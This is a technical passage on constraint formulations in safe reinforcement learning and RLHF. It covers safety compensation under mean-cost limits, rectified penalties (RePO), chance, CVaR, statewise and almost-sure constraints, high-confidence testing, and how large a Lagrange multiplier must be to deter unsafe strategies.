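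Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume costs between 0 and 1 and note that ruling out negative costs is important for their theory. One of their proofs tracks the remaining budget. If costs are never negative, an agent that ends an episode within budget must have been within budget at every step, whereas negative costs would let it exceed the budget partway through and still end within it.

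The cost models in language-model training usually give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones, and a very safe answer can score far below zero. In the average, such an answer offsets the positive scores of harmful answers. When cost is a count of violations, an episode with no violations can offset at most d of cost elsewhere, but a learned score has no such limit.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its toy case, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, although half of the answers are unsafe. At these costs, the model could give unsafe answers to two thirds of prompts and still meet the limit. If the cost of its safe answers fell to −20, the allowed share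 would rise to four fifths.

Compensation also affects which answers training improves. Lowering a safe answer's cost from −10 to −16 reduces the total cost by as much as lowering an unsafe answer's cost from 5 to −1. Under the Lagrangian, training favors whichever change loses less reward. The policy may therefore become more cautious on prompts it already answered safely while its harmful answers stay the same.

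### Penalising only the positive costs

Peng and colleagues tested for compensation by training the language model Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, on which its mean cost started above, near and below zero. On the set with mean cost below zero, the model already met the expected constraint, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make it safer. At the end of fine-tuning, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe.

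Their alternative, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost C of an answer with max(C, 0). The objective becomes

E[ R − λ max(C, 0) ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where R is the helpfulness score and the KL term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model π_ref. In the toy case the rectified costs are 0 and 5, so the safe answer no longer pays for the unsafe one. The mean of max(C, 0) is zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost.

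PPO uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer is than the policy's usual one. An unsafe answer can have a favourable cost advantage if it is less harmful than usual, so cutting off the advantage at zero would not identify the unsafe answers. RePO instead splits each batch by the cost of the complete answer. For safe answers it uses only the reward objective L_R, and for unsafe ones it uses (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ), where L_C is the cost objective. It then adds a multiple of the batch's mean rectified cost to λ.

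Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains a model directly on preference data, first for helpfulness and then for safety. They used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, which they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. The helpfulness column gives the change in mean reward from the starting model.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Mean cost | Answers with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4o |
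|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instructions only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
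| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF brought the mean cost far below the limit of 0, but more than 9% of answers still exceeded it. RePO reduced that share to about 4%, though its mean cost was only slightly lower. On Llama3.2-3B, the share fell from 23% to 9%. RePO also scored better on helpfulness than Safe RLHF, which makes sense because it gives the model no incentive to make safe answers even more cautious.

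The cost model that supplied the penalty in training also produced the cost figures, so they may make all of the methods look safer than they are. GPT-4o, a separate model that scored answers mostly on other sets of prompts, rated many more answers unsafe. It also ranked SACPO above Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, the reverse of the cost model's ranking, but it ranked RePO first on both models tested.

RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison between them as a test of rectification alone. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B was one that Safe RLHF's developers had released. On Llama3.2-3B, the two methods had different learning rates, and the reported settings scale the reward down to a twentieth for RePO but not for Safe RLHF. Some of the gain may come from these differences.

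Both models are now old. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test on Qwen2.5-3B, which is also small. The starting model had a mean cost of about 0, and only 55% of its answers were safe. Safe RLHF with a mean-cost limit of −10 raised this to 93%, so a strict enough limit on the mean can remove most of the unsafe answers. Training with a constraint that counted only the costliest answers reached 97%, but with a higher mean cost, so ranking the two trained models by mean cost would have picked the one with more unsafe answers.

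The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that Chittepu and colleagues did not use in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the tail-constrained model above Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, below it on 25%, and equal to it on the rest. The difference was within the variation between training runs. The tail-constrained model was also less helpful.

The effect of a rectified penalty depends on where the max is applied. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues also use a rectified penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), but they apply it to the mean cost after subtracting the limit. In the toy case this penalty would be zero, because the mean is already below 0. They chose this form because, they argue, enforcing safety on every sample would make training brittle. Their cost model also gives scores between 0 and 1, which makes compensation less of a problem.

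### The price of rectifying

The mean of max(C, 0) is never negative, so no policy can bring it strictly below a limit of 0, and Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues say that the duality gap is then very likely to be positive. The two-route robot with a budget of 0 had no duality gap, but its λ never decreased.

RePO's λ also can only grow, because each update adds zero or a positive amount. A language model that samples its words gives some probability to almost any answer, including harmful ones, so the mean rectified cost is unlikely to reach exactly zero and λ keeps rising. Peng and colleagues therefore capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO applies a fixed penalty to positive costs, and the proof that it enforces the strict constraint no longer applies. An unsafe answer can then still score higher in training than a safe one if its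 extra reward exceeds the capped penalty.

Rectification also makes errors in the cost model matter more. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model gave an unsafe score to an answer that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. Under an expected constraint, a few false alarms have little effect on the mean cost, but RePO penalises the model for each one.

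Rectification also doesn't distinguish between many mild violations and a few severe ones. One answer with a cost of 50 adds as much to the penalty as ten answers with a cost of 5.

### When an average is the right thing to limit

An expected constraint is appropriate when only the total matters and no single episode can do lasting damage. For example, a company pays for the total electricity its robots use, so a trip that uses more than usual can be offset by one that uses less, and over thousands of trips the total will be close to the expected one. But a limit on a drone's expected energy use does not rule out a flight that drains the battery. If the battery holds 100 units of energy and a flight uses 60 on average, a flight that needs 110 still ends in a crash.

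For accidents of that kind, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) treats a constraint at every step as essential. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring safety with certainty usually lowers the reward, so the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the problem needs. Applying the strictest standard to an electricity bill, for example, would lower the reward for no benefit.

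An accepted error rate is also a limit on an average. If a spam filter has a cost of 1 for each genuine email it blocks and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is its error rate, and a budget of 0.001 allows it to block an average of one email in a thousand. The operator still has to decide which emails to average over. A filter could meet this budget overall while blocking most of the genuine mail in a language that few customers use. A separate budget for each language, with its own multiplier, would prevent this if the operator knows which groups to protect and has enough data to measure the error rate in each.

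## Can a constraint be made to hold in every state or episode, or with high probability?

A separate budget for each group of users still limits only the average cost within that group. The expected-cost constraint is E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of one episode and d is the budget. A designer who needs a stronger guarantee can instead limit how often an episode goes over budget, the cost of the worst episodes, the expected cost from each starting state, or the cost of every episode.

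### Limiting how often an episode goes over budget

A chance constraint requires

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of episodes that may exceed the budget. Every fast trip by the two-route robot costs 1 and exceeds the budget of 0.1, so with δ = 0.1 the robot may go fast on one trip in ten, exactly as under the expected constraint. With δ = 0.01, p falls to 0.01 and the expected reward to 4.06.

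A chance constraint ignores how far over budget an episode goes, so it is not always a stronger requirement than a limit on the mean, although Lu and Yi (2026) describe it as one in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. If the robot can also cross the railway line, with a reward of 704 and a cost of 100, its best policy at δ = 0.1 is to cross on one trip in ten. The mean cost is then 10, a hundred times what the expected constraint allows. A designer who worries about frequency and severity can impose both constraints.

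Problems with chance constraints are harder to solve because the constraints depend on how costs combine within an episode. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day and should go fast at most once a day. Under one policy, a coin toss each morning makes both trips fast or both slow. Under another, the coin toss decides which of the two trips is fast. Each trip is fast half the time under both policies, so the occupancy measures are the same. But the first policy breaks the daily limit on half the days, while the second never does.

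The feasible policies may not form a convex set either. Suppose the robot chooses its speed on each trip independently and may break the daily limit on 10% of days. It can go fast every morning and on one afternoon in ten, or the other way round. Under the average of these two policies, the robot goes fast 55% of the time on each trip and breaks the limit on about 30% of days. Both the linear programme and the proof of a zero duality gap relied on such averages being feasible.

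One way to keep the probability of a violation below δ is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ. An episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can't exceed that expected number. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly relaxes chance constraints to weighted averages. It proves that the relaxed problem keeps the original safety level if safe enough policies exist, and that its duality gap is almost zero. Counting steps makes an episode with 20 unsafe steps count 20 times, so the policy may have to be much safer than δ requires. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this by applying primal-dual updates to the probability itself.

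Lu and Yi keep the original constraint and track how much of the budget is left. They build a table in which the entry q(s, b, h) is the probability that the budget will run out, given state s, remaining budget b and time h. At the final time, the entry is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is the average of the entries that can follow it, so an algorithm can fill in the table backwards, much as it would for an ordinary reward.

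The algorithm has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, so for each entry it uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data. It also rounds the starting budget down and each cost up. If the resulting probability is at most δ, the policy satisfies the chance constraint with high confidence. The same samples can certify any policy in the table's class, including one chosen after looking at the data.

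The number of samples this takes grows with

|S| |A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable loss of reward compared with the best policy whose violation probability is at most δ − ρ, where ρ is a safety margin. Halving ρ quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do much better. But they assume a small number of states, a simulator that can sample from any of them, and a solver that finds the best certified policy, though finding it may take a very long time. The rounding can also reject a safe policy whose episodes often end just under budget.

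### Limiting the mean of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of severity by averaging the cost of the worst episodes. For the worst share δ of episodes, the constraint is

CVaR(C) = min over ν of [ ν + (1/δ) E max(C − ν, 0) ] ≤ d

The minimising ν is the cost at which the worst share of episodes begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed ν. The earlier policy had a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, so its CVaR for the worst tenth is 100, which exceeds the limit of 25.

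With the same d and δ, any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the expected constraint and the chance constraint. For the two-route robot, the worst tenth of trips has an average cost of 10p when p is at most 0.1. A limit of 0.1 therefore gives p = 0.01 and a reward of 4.06. Adding the railway raises the best reward to 4.07, with one crossing in 10,000 trips instead of one in 1,000.

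For a fixed ν, this constrains the expected amount by which episodes exceed ν, so Lagrangian training still applies. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) first updates the policy with λ and the threshold ν fixed, then runs the new policy and uses those episodes to update both.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) points out that an algorithm has to estimate both the tail of the cost distribution and how that tail changes with the policy. With δ = 0.01, only about ten episodes in a thousand fall in the tail.

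Neither CVaR nor a chance constraint protects particular starting states. The medical chatbot that gave dangerous answers to 1% of its users would satisfy a chance constraint with δ = 0.02, even though everyone who asked about those medicines was in that 1%.

### Limiting the expected cost from each starting state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, instead give every feasible starting state its own limit:

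J_C(s) ≤ d for every starting state s from which some policy can meet the limit

J_C(s) is the expected total cost of an episode that starts in s. The restriction to feasible states is necessary because, from some states, no policy can satisfy the constraint. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so if it starts 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed, no policy can prevent a collision. Yu, Ma and colleagues, in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that staying safe indefinitely is possible only from some states.

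Each state now needs its own multiplier λ(s), and the Lagrangian becomes

E[ J_R(s) − λ(s)(J_C(s) − d) ]

where the average is over starting states. The penalty therefore rises wherever the cost is too high, however low it is elsewhere.

A robot with a camera has far too many possible states to store a separate multiplier for each one, so feasible actor-critic trains a neural network that takes a state and outputs its multiplier, λ(s). Other networks estimate future reward and cost from each state. Primal-dual training then updates the multiplier network instead of a single λ.

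The multipliers also show where the task is dangerous. If the robot can easily stay within the limit from a state, λ(s) falls to zero. If the limit prevents it from earning more reward there, λ(s) settles at a positive value. The cost from an infeasible state always exceeds d, so λ(s) keeps growing. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues treated any value above 2 as a sign that a state was infeasible. They chose this threshold to suit the scale of the rewards and costs.

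If every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the statewise constraint also meets the expected one, because if the expected cost from each state is at most d, so is the average over states. The statewise problem therefore has fewer policies to choose from, and its best reward can be no higher than under the expected constraint.

Suppose the two-route robot is equally likely to start in any of ten buildings, and the fast route earns 20 in one of them and 10 in the others. Under the expected constraint, the robot always takes the fast route in the high-reward building and never in the others, for an average reward of 5.6. Under the statewise constraint, it takes the fast route one time in ten in every building, and the average falls to 4.7. The statewise multiplier is 16 in the high-reward building and 6 in the others.

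Ma and colleagues also claim the opposite inequality, that the statewise reward is at least as high, under convexity assumptions that they admit may be too strong. If every starting state is feasible, both results can hold only when the two rewards are equal, which they are not for this robot. If some starting states are infeasible, the statewise constraint does not apply to them but the expected constraint still counts their cost, so either reward could be higher.

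In two simulated robot tasks, the limit allowed unsafe behaviour on up to 10% of steps. The table shows how many of 100 test episodes exceeded it. TRPO-Lagrangian is like PPO-Lagrangian but updates the policy with an older method.

| Method | Button task: reward | Unsafe steps | Episodes over limit | Goal task: reward | Unsafe steps | Episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible actor-critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
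| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

Feasible actor-critic had far fewer bad episodes, but its average was also well below the limit, while the other methods' averages ended up close to or above it. A method whose average is right at the limit will often exceed it in about half its episodes. Ma and colleagues did not test a single multiplier with a stricter limit, which might also have removed many bad episodes. The underlying learning algorithms also differed, so the multiplier network may not explain the whole improvement.

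The limit for each state still applies to an average over what happens after the episode starts. The robot with ten buildings takes the full risk on one trip in ten from each building.

### Why multipliers for each state are unstable

Ma and colleagues made training steadier by waiting to train the multiplier network until costs were close to the limit, but they list oscillation as a remaining problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the oscillation to several causes.

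The first also affects a single multiplier. Each multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it is too low while the policy is becoming dangerous and too high after the policy has improved. This lag is why the two-route robot's λ kept crossing 6.

Using a network to represent λ makes this worse because states share its weights. Raising λ at the edge of a hazard can also raise it in safe areas nearby, where the robot becomes too cautious. Once the robot learns to avoid the hazard, it collects less data there, and later updates can erase the penalty even though the hazard is still as dangerous.

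The usual update also changes the multipliers by the wrong amounts. The training loop should add a multiple of the violation to each λ(s). But a gradient step changes the network's weights, and the effect on λ(s) depends on how the network computes it, so two states with the same violation can receive very different increases in λ.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts on the policy immediately, before the multipliers catch up. They also calculate the value that each multiplier should have next,

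max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

and train the network to match these values. F(s) is the expected discounted number of future violations from s, and ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. (It is not the safety margin in Lu and Yi's formula.) Whenever the overall violation is above 1/ρ, the algorithm raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

Averaged over eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, the method had the best balance of high reward and low cost. Its training curves also fluctuated less than those of the earlier multiplier network. Returning to the usual gradient update while keeping the squared penalty increased the oscillations, so the matching step seems to matter.

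In these tests, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the strict rule F(s) ≤ 0 to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to avoid an overly cautious policy. The relaxed rule permits a 10% chance of an immediate violation if no others follow. Their convergence proof assumes that the network can represent any multiplier function and that expected reward is a concave function of the policy. The second assumption fails even in the task where the robot had to enter a corridor and then pick up a parcel.

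### Keeping every episode within budget

The strictest version requires the constraint to hold almost surely, meaning P(C ≤ d) = 1. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of landing safely may not be enough.

Their method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d, and after each step

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t, a_t))/γ

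Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, because later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them. Costs cannot be negative, so once z falls below zero, the episode cannot get back within budget. The agent receives the ordinary reward while z is at least zero, and a penalty of −n instead once z is negative.

This is an ordinary MDP with one more state variable, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it, and there is no multiplier to learn. The policy can take more risks when more of the budget is left. Sootla and colleagues can also train one policy for many budgets by varying the starting budget during training.

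Tracking the budget can greatly reduce the reward lost to a strict constraint. If the two-route robot makes ten trips a day with a daily budget of 1, it can take the fast route once and the slow route nine times, earning 46. A robot that takes the fast route with probability 0.1 on each trip earns the same on average but exceeds the daily budget on about a quarter of days.

With a single trip and a budget of 0.1, however, one fast trip exceeds the budget. It also breaks a rule that allows no violations. In both cases, the robot must choose p = 0, which earns 4.

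An infinite penalty would enforce the constraint exactly, but training needs a finite penalty n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. At any particular n, the agent may still risk violating the constraint. Suppose an icy shortcut earns the robot 20, except that one time in a hundred it collides and gets −n instead. The shortcut has a higher expected return than the slow route unless n is above 1,580. If the shortcut earned 200, n would have to be above 19,400.

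If chance events can cause a violation whatever the agent does, no policy satisfies the constraint. An agent that is still learning may also have to find out which actions are dangerous by trying them. According to *Statewise Constrained Policy Optimization*, no method can guarantee that every step is safe during training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### Being more confident that the average is within budget

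A designer can also keep the constraint on expected cost and require a high-confidence guarantee that the trained policy meets it. Here δ is the maximum probability that training returns a policy whose mean cost is too high, whereas in a chance constraint δ is the maximum share of one policy's episodes that may go over budget.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the second idea to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. The trained model answers these prompts, a cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the mean cost:

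U = mean score + t × (standard deviation)/√m

Here m is the number of prompts, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 when m is large. The procedure returns the model if U is at most 0 and otherwise reports that it found no solution. For example, if the scores have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 8, the model passes with 4,000 prompts, where U is −0.04, but fails with 1,000, where U is 0.12.

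To make the model more likely to pass the final safety test, HC-RLHF trains it under a stricter constraint. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the sum within the limit. The test still needs prompts not used in training, because a model adjusted many times to do well on one set of prompts will look safer on that set than it is.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned a model whose mean cost was too high. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this result is reasonable support for the guarantee. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

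Another experiment trained Llama3.2-3B at each of five limits on the mean cost: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. With one run per limit, the experiment does not measure how often either method fails.

The guarantee also does not mean that 90% of the models that pass are safe. If the training step always produced slightly unsafe models, up to one in ten could pass by luck, and all of those would be unsafe.

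The test still checks the mean score from a cost model over a fixed mix of prompts. The model in the safety-compensation example would pass even though half of its answers are unsafe, and a larger test set would only make it more certain to pass. The guarantee no longer applies if users start asking different questions, and it does not cover mistakes by the cost model.

A designer could instead test how often violations occur. To be 95% confident that fewer than one episode in 1,000 goes over budget, the designer would need about 3,000 test episodes with no violations.

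The table compares these constraints for a single trip by the two-route robot, with d = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The last row assumes a test of 1,000 trips, which the robot passes if it goes fast on at most 88 of them.

| Constraint | What it promises | What it needs | What it gives up | Best p and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The mean cost is within budget | An estimate of the mean | Control over single episodes and starting states | 0.1; 4.6 |
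| Chance constraint | At most a share δ of episodes go over budget | The probability of a violation, often found by tracking the budget | Any limit on severity; an easily solved problem | 0.1; 4.6 |
| CVaR | The worst share δ of episodes has a mean cost within budget | Enough episodes to estimate the tail | Reward from rare, costly actions | 0.01; 4.06 |
| Statewise | The expected cost is within budget from every feasible start | A cost estimate and a multiplier for each state | Reward from concentrating risk in a few places; stable training | 0.1 from each start; 4.6 |
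| Almost sure | Every episode is within budget | A record of the remaining budget, and a policy that can always avoid violations | All reward that carries a risk of going over | 0; 4 |
| High-confidence expected cost | Training returns a policy with too high a mean cost with probability at most δ | Separate test data that match later use | A safety margin, and sometimes any policy at all | About 0.088; 4.5 |

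## How large must a penalty be to hold against the task reward?

A penalty changes what an agent does only if breaking the constraint costs the agent more than it gains. Suppose an unsafe policy has expected reward R_u and expected cost C_u, and the best safe alternative has a reward of R_s and a lower cost of C_s. Under the Lagrangian, the safe policy scores higher when

R_s − λC_s > R_u − λC_u

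which rearranges to

λ > (R_u − R_s)/(C_u − C_s)

So λ has to exceed the extra reward divided by the extra cost. For the two-route robot, the threshold is (10 − 4)/(1 − 0) = 6. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it, but multiplying both by ten raises it to 60. Improving the safe alternative lowers the threshold. If a new ramp let the robot earn 8 on the slow route, a penalty of just over 2 would be enough.

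Suppose the designer fixes the penalty at 20, more than three times the threshold. The robot then always takes the slow route. But if the new contract from the earlier example raises the fast route's reward to 100, the threshold rises to 96. The fast route is still worth 80 after the penalty, so the robot takes it on every trip.

A learned multiplier can fail in the same way if it has a cap, like the ones Peng and colleagues used. With a cap of 50, the robot's multiplier would rise to 50 and stay there. The fast route would still be worth 50, so the robot would exceed its budget on average for as long as training continued.

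### When the agent finds a better unsafe strategy

The threshold can also jump when the rewards stay the same. The condition has to hold against every unsafe strategy the agent can find, and early in training the agent has found only a few. Suppose λ has settled near 6 and the robot then discovers a shortcut through a hospital ward, with a reward of 100 and a cost of 1. Deterring the robot from taking the shortcut requires a λ above 96. This number could not be inferred from the earlier data, because λ had been adjusted only for the routes the robot had tried.

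A fixed penalty of 20 might have worked on thousands of earlier trips, and it would still fail as soon as the robot learned about the ward. A learned multiplier without a cap would eventually reach 96, but the robot would keep using the shortcut until then.

An unsafe strategy is hardest to deter when it earns a lot and the cost function underestimates its harm, so the strategies that need the largest λ aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Crossing the railway line earns 704 and has a cost of 100, so a λ of just over 7 deters it. If the cost function gave the ward shortcut a cost of only 0.5, deterring it would take a λ of more than 192.

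### An upper bound on the price

A designer can put a limit on λ* without listing every strategy. Let J* be the best reward that any policy can earn within the budget, and let π_s be a policy with a cost strictly below the budget. Then

λ* ≤ (J* − J_R(π_s)) / (d − J_C(π_s))

The top of the fraction is the reward that the agent gives up by following π_s, and the bottom is the slack, or unused budget, that π_s leaves. The proof takes a few lines. Because the duality gap is zero, the highest value of the Lagrangian at λ* is J*. No policy can exceed that value, including π_s, so

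J* ≥ J_R(π_s) + λ*(d − J_C(π_s))

Subtracting J_R(π_s) from both sides and dividing by the slack gives the bound.

For the robot, the best reward within budget is 4.6, and the slow route earns 4 with a slack of 0.1, so the bound is (4.6 − 4)/0.1 = 6. If the fast route earns 100, the best reward within budget is 13.6, and the bound is 96. In both cases the bound equals λ*, because the slow route is one of the best policies at λ*. A safe policy that earns less with the same slack gives a looser bound. For example, staying in the depot earns 0 at zero cost, which gives a bound of 4.6/0.1 = 46 under the original rewards.

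The designer doesn't know J* before training, but can replace it in the bound with any number at least as large. Using 10, the best reward without a constraint, gives a bound of 60 on λ*. If the reward has a known ceiling, using that ceiling gives a bound that also covers strategies the agent hasn't discovered yet. For example, if the designer clips the reward for a trip at 20, λ* is at most (20 − 4)/0.1 = 160. Without such a ceiling, no cap on λ is certain to be high enough.

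### Little slack can mean a very high price

The slack is in the denominator, so the bound can become very large when even the safest policies only just meet the budget. A small slack doesn't always raise λ*, however. If the two-route robot's budget falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the best reward within budget falls to 4.006, but λ* is still 6. λ* rises when the last reduction in cost requires giving up more reward per unit of cost.

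Suppose the slow route has a blind corner that gives it a cost of 0.01, and the robot can avoid this cost only by staying in the depot and earning nothing. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy mixes the slow and fast routes, and λ* is 6/0.99, or about 6.1. With a budget of 0.005, the robot has to stay in the depot half of the time and take the slow route the other half, for an average reward of 2. Staying in the depot all the time would leave a slack of 0.005, so the bound on λ* is 2/0.005 = 400, and λ* equals this bound.

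At any λ between 6.1 and 400, the robot always takes the slow route, and its cost is twice the smaller budget. If a designer saw the fast trips stop at λ = 7 and raised λ to 100 for extra safety, the robot's behaviour would not change.

### Why a huge penalty is not a free remedy

Setting λ so high that no realistic reward could outweigh it also discourages behaviour that the budget allows, because the penalty applies to every unit of cost. In the depot example, a λ of 1,000 keeps the robot in the depot permanently, where it earns nothing, although a budget of 0.1 would let it earn about 4.5.

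A large λ also makes learning noisier. Suppose a robot is learning which of two ways of carrying a parcel earns slightly more, and one trip in 1,000 has an accident with a cost of 1, whatever the robot does. Each accident subtracts λ from the score of whichever way the robot was using. The standard deviation of this penalty is about 0.3 per trip when λ is 10 and 32 when λ is 1,000. If accidents are the main source of noise, the number of trips needed to find the better way grows with λ², so the robot needs 10,000 times as many trips when λ is 1,000 as when it is 10.

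Some training code divides the combined update by 1 + λ to avoid huge steps. At λ = 1,000, this leaves the task reward with about a thousandth of its original weight, so the agent learns the task very slowly.

In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) found that a larger penalty helped only up to a point. They trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each run against others in the same batch. The battery had to be between 54.8% and 55.2% full at the end of a 3,605-step trip. The penalty was λ times the distance outside this range, plus a small fixed amount for any miss.

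Rownak and colleagues capped the learned multiplier λ at values from 100 to 1,000. In the main runs, λ stayed close to its cap. They measured the share of trips that met the target during the last fifth of training, which was 39.8% with a cap of 100, rose to 79.7% at 350 and fell to 49.2% at 1,000. They attribute the low share at 100 to a weak constraint signal and the fall at 1,000 to noisier gradients.

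The sweep used a single random seed. With λ capped at 350, four seeds gave results from 66.9% to 84.0%, so one run is weak evidence of whether 350 is better than 300 or 500. The overall rise and fall is more credible because the results at 100 and 1,000 are well outside that range. The fall also depended on the weight of a separate term that favoured trips ending near the target. With a smaller weight on that term, λ = 1,000 reached 58.1%.

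The effect of a multiplier of 350 depends on the units. The code measured battery charge as a fraction, so the penalty for missing the range by one percentage point was 350 × 0.01 = 3.5 plus a fixed 0.5, or 4 in total, compared with a total trip reward of about −234.

### How well can a fixed penalty hit a cost limit?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of λ in eight simulated robot tasks. Four required a robot to navigate without entering forbidden areas or touching certain objects, and the other four required it to run as fast as possible under a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per value.

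The code rescaled the cost gradient to give reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1, so its values of λ are not in units of raw reward. For the two-route robot, this rescaling would put the threshold at 1 whether the fast route earned 10 or 100. But in a task with many states, the scaling factor depends on the whole policy, so an unusually large reward for violating the constraint in a few states could still outweigh the penalty.

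Plotting reward against cost showed how much reward the agent loses as the cost limit tightens. The slope of the curve at a given limit is the shadow price, which is the λ needed to enforce that limit. In a task where the robot circles an area, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it, so lowering the limit from 25 to 10 would require a much larger λ. In a button-pressing task, the slope hardly changed.

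For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The curve of the best achievable rewards is concave, so it can't have this shape. Training must have missed the best policies for some values of λ, or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied distorted the curve.

They then chose a fixed λ for each of two cost limits by finding where the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit. They compared these fixed values with λ learned by the gradient update from step 4 of the training loop and with λ learned by a PID controller, which in these tests also responded to the size of the current violation. The table gives the average reward and cost over ten seeds for the running tasks.

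| Robot | Cost limit | Fixed λ: reward | Cost | Gradient update: reward | Cost | PID: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 | 6.3 | 1,683 | 24.5 | 1,444 | 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 | 429 | 1,683 | 358 | 1,713 | 347 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 | 3.0 | 3,128 | 22.6 | 3,132 | 29.8 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 | 410 | 3,400 | 382 | 4,089 | 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 | 4.8 | 2,746 | 22.3 | 2,965 | 16.8 |
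| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 | 284 | 2,940 | 315 | 3,366 | 387 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 | 0.5 | 3,387 | 27.8 | 3,332 | 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 | 506 | 2,727 | 323 | 2,204 | 377 |

At a limit of 25, the fixed penalties were much too strict, and the Ant robot's average reward was negative. At 400, three of the four penalties were too weak. Each choice of λ drew on 250 training runs for that task, but the penalties still did not reliably hit the limit. Results also varied widely between seeds.

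The eight tasks and two limits gave 16 cases. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the gradient update had the highest average reward in 7 cases, the PID controller in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2. No method met the limit in the remaining case. The best method sometimes changed with the limit. For Hopper, the gradient update was best at 25 and the PID controller at 400, while for Ant it was the other way round.

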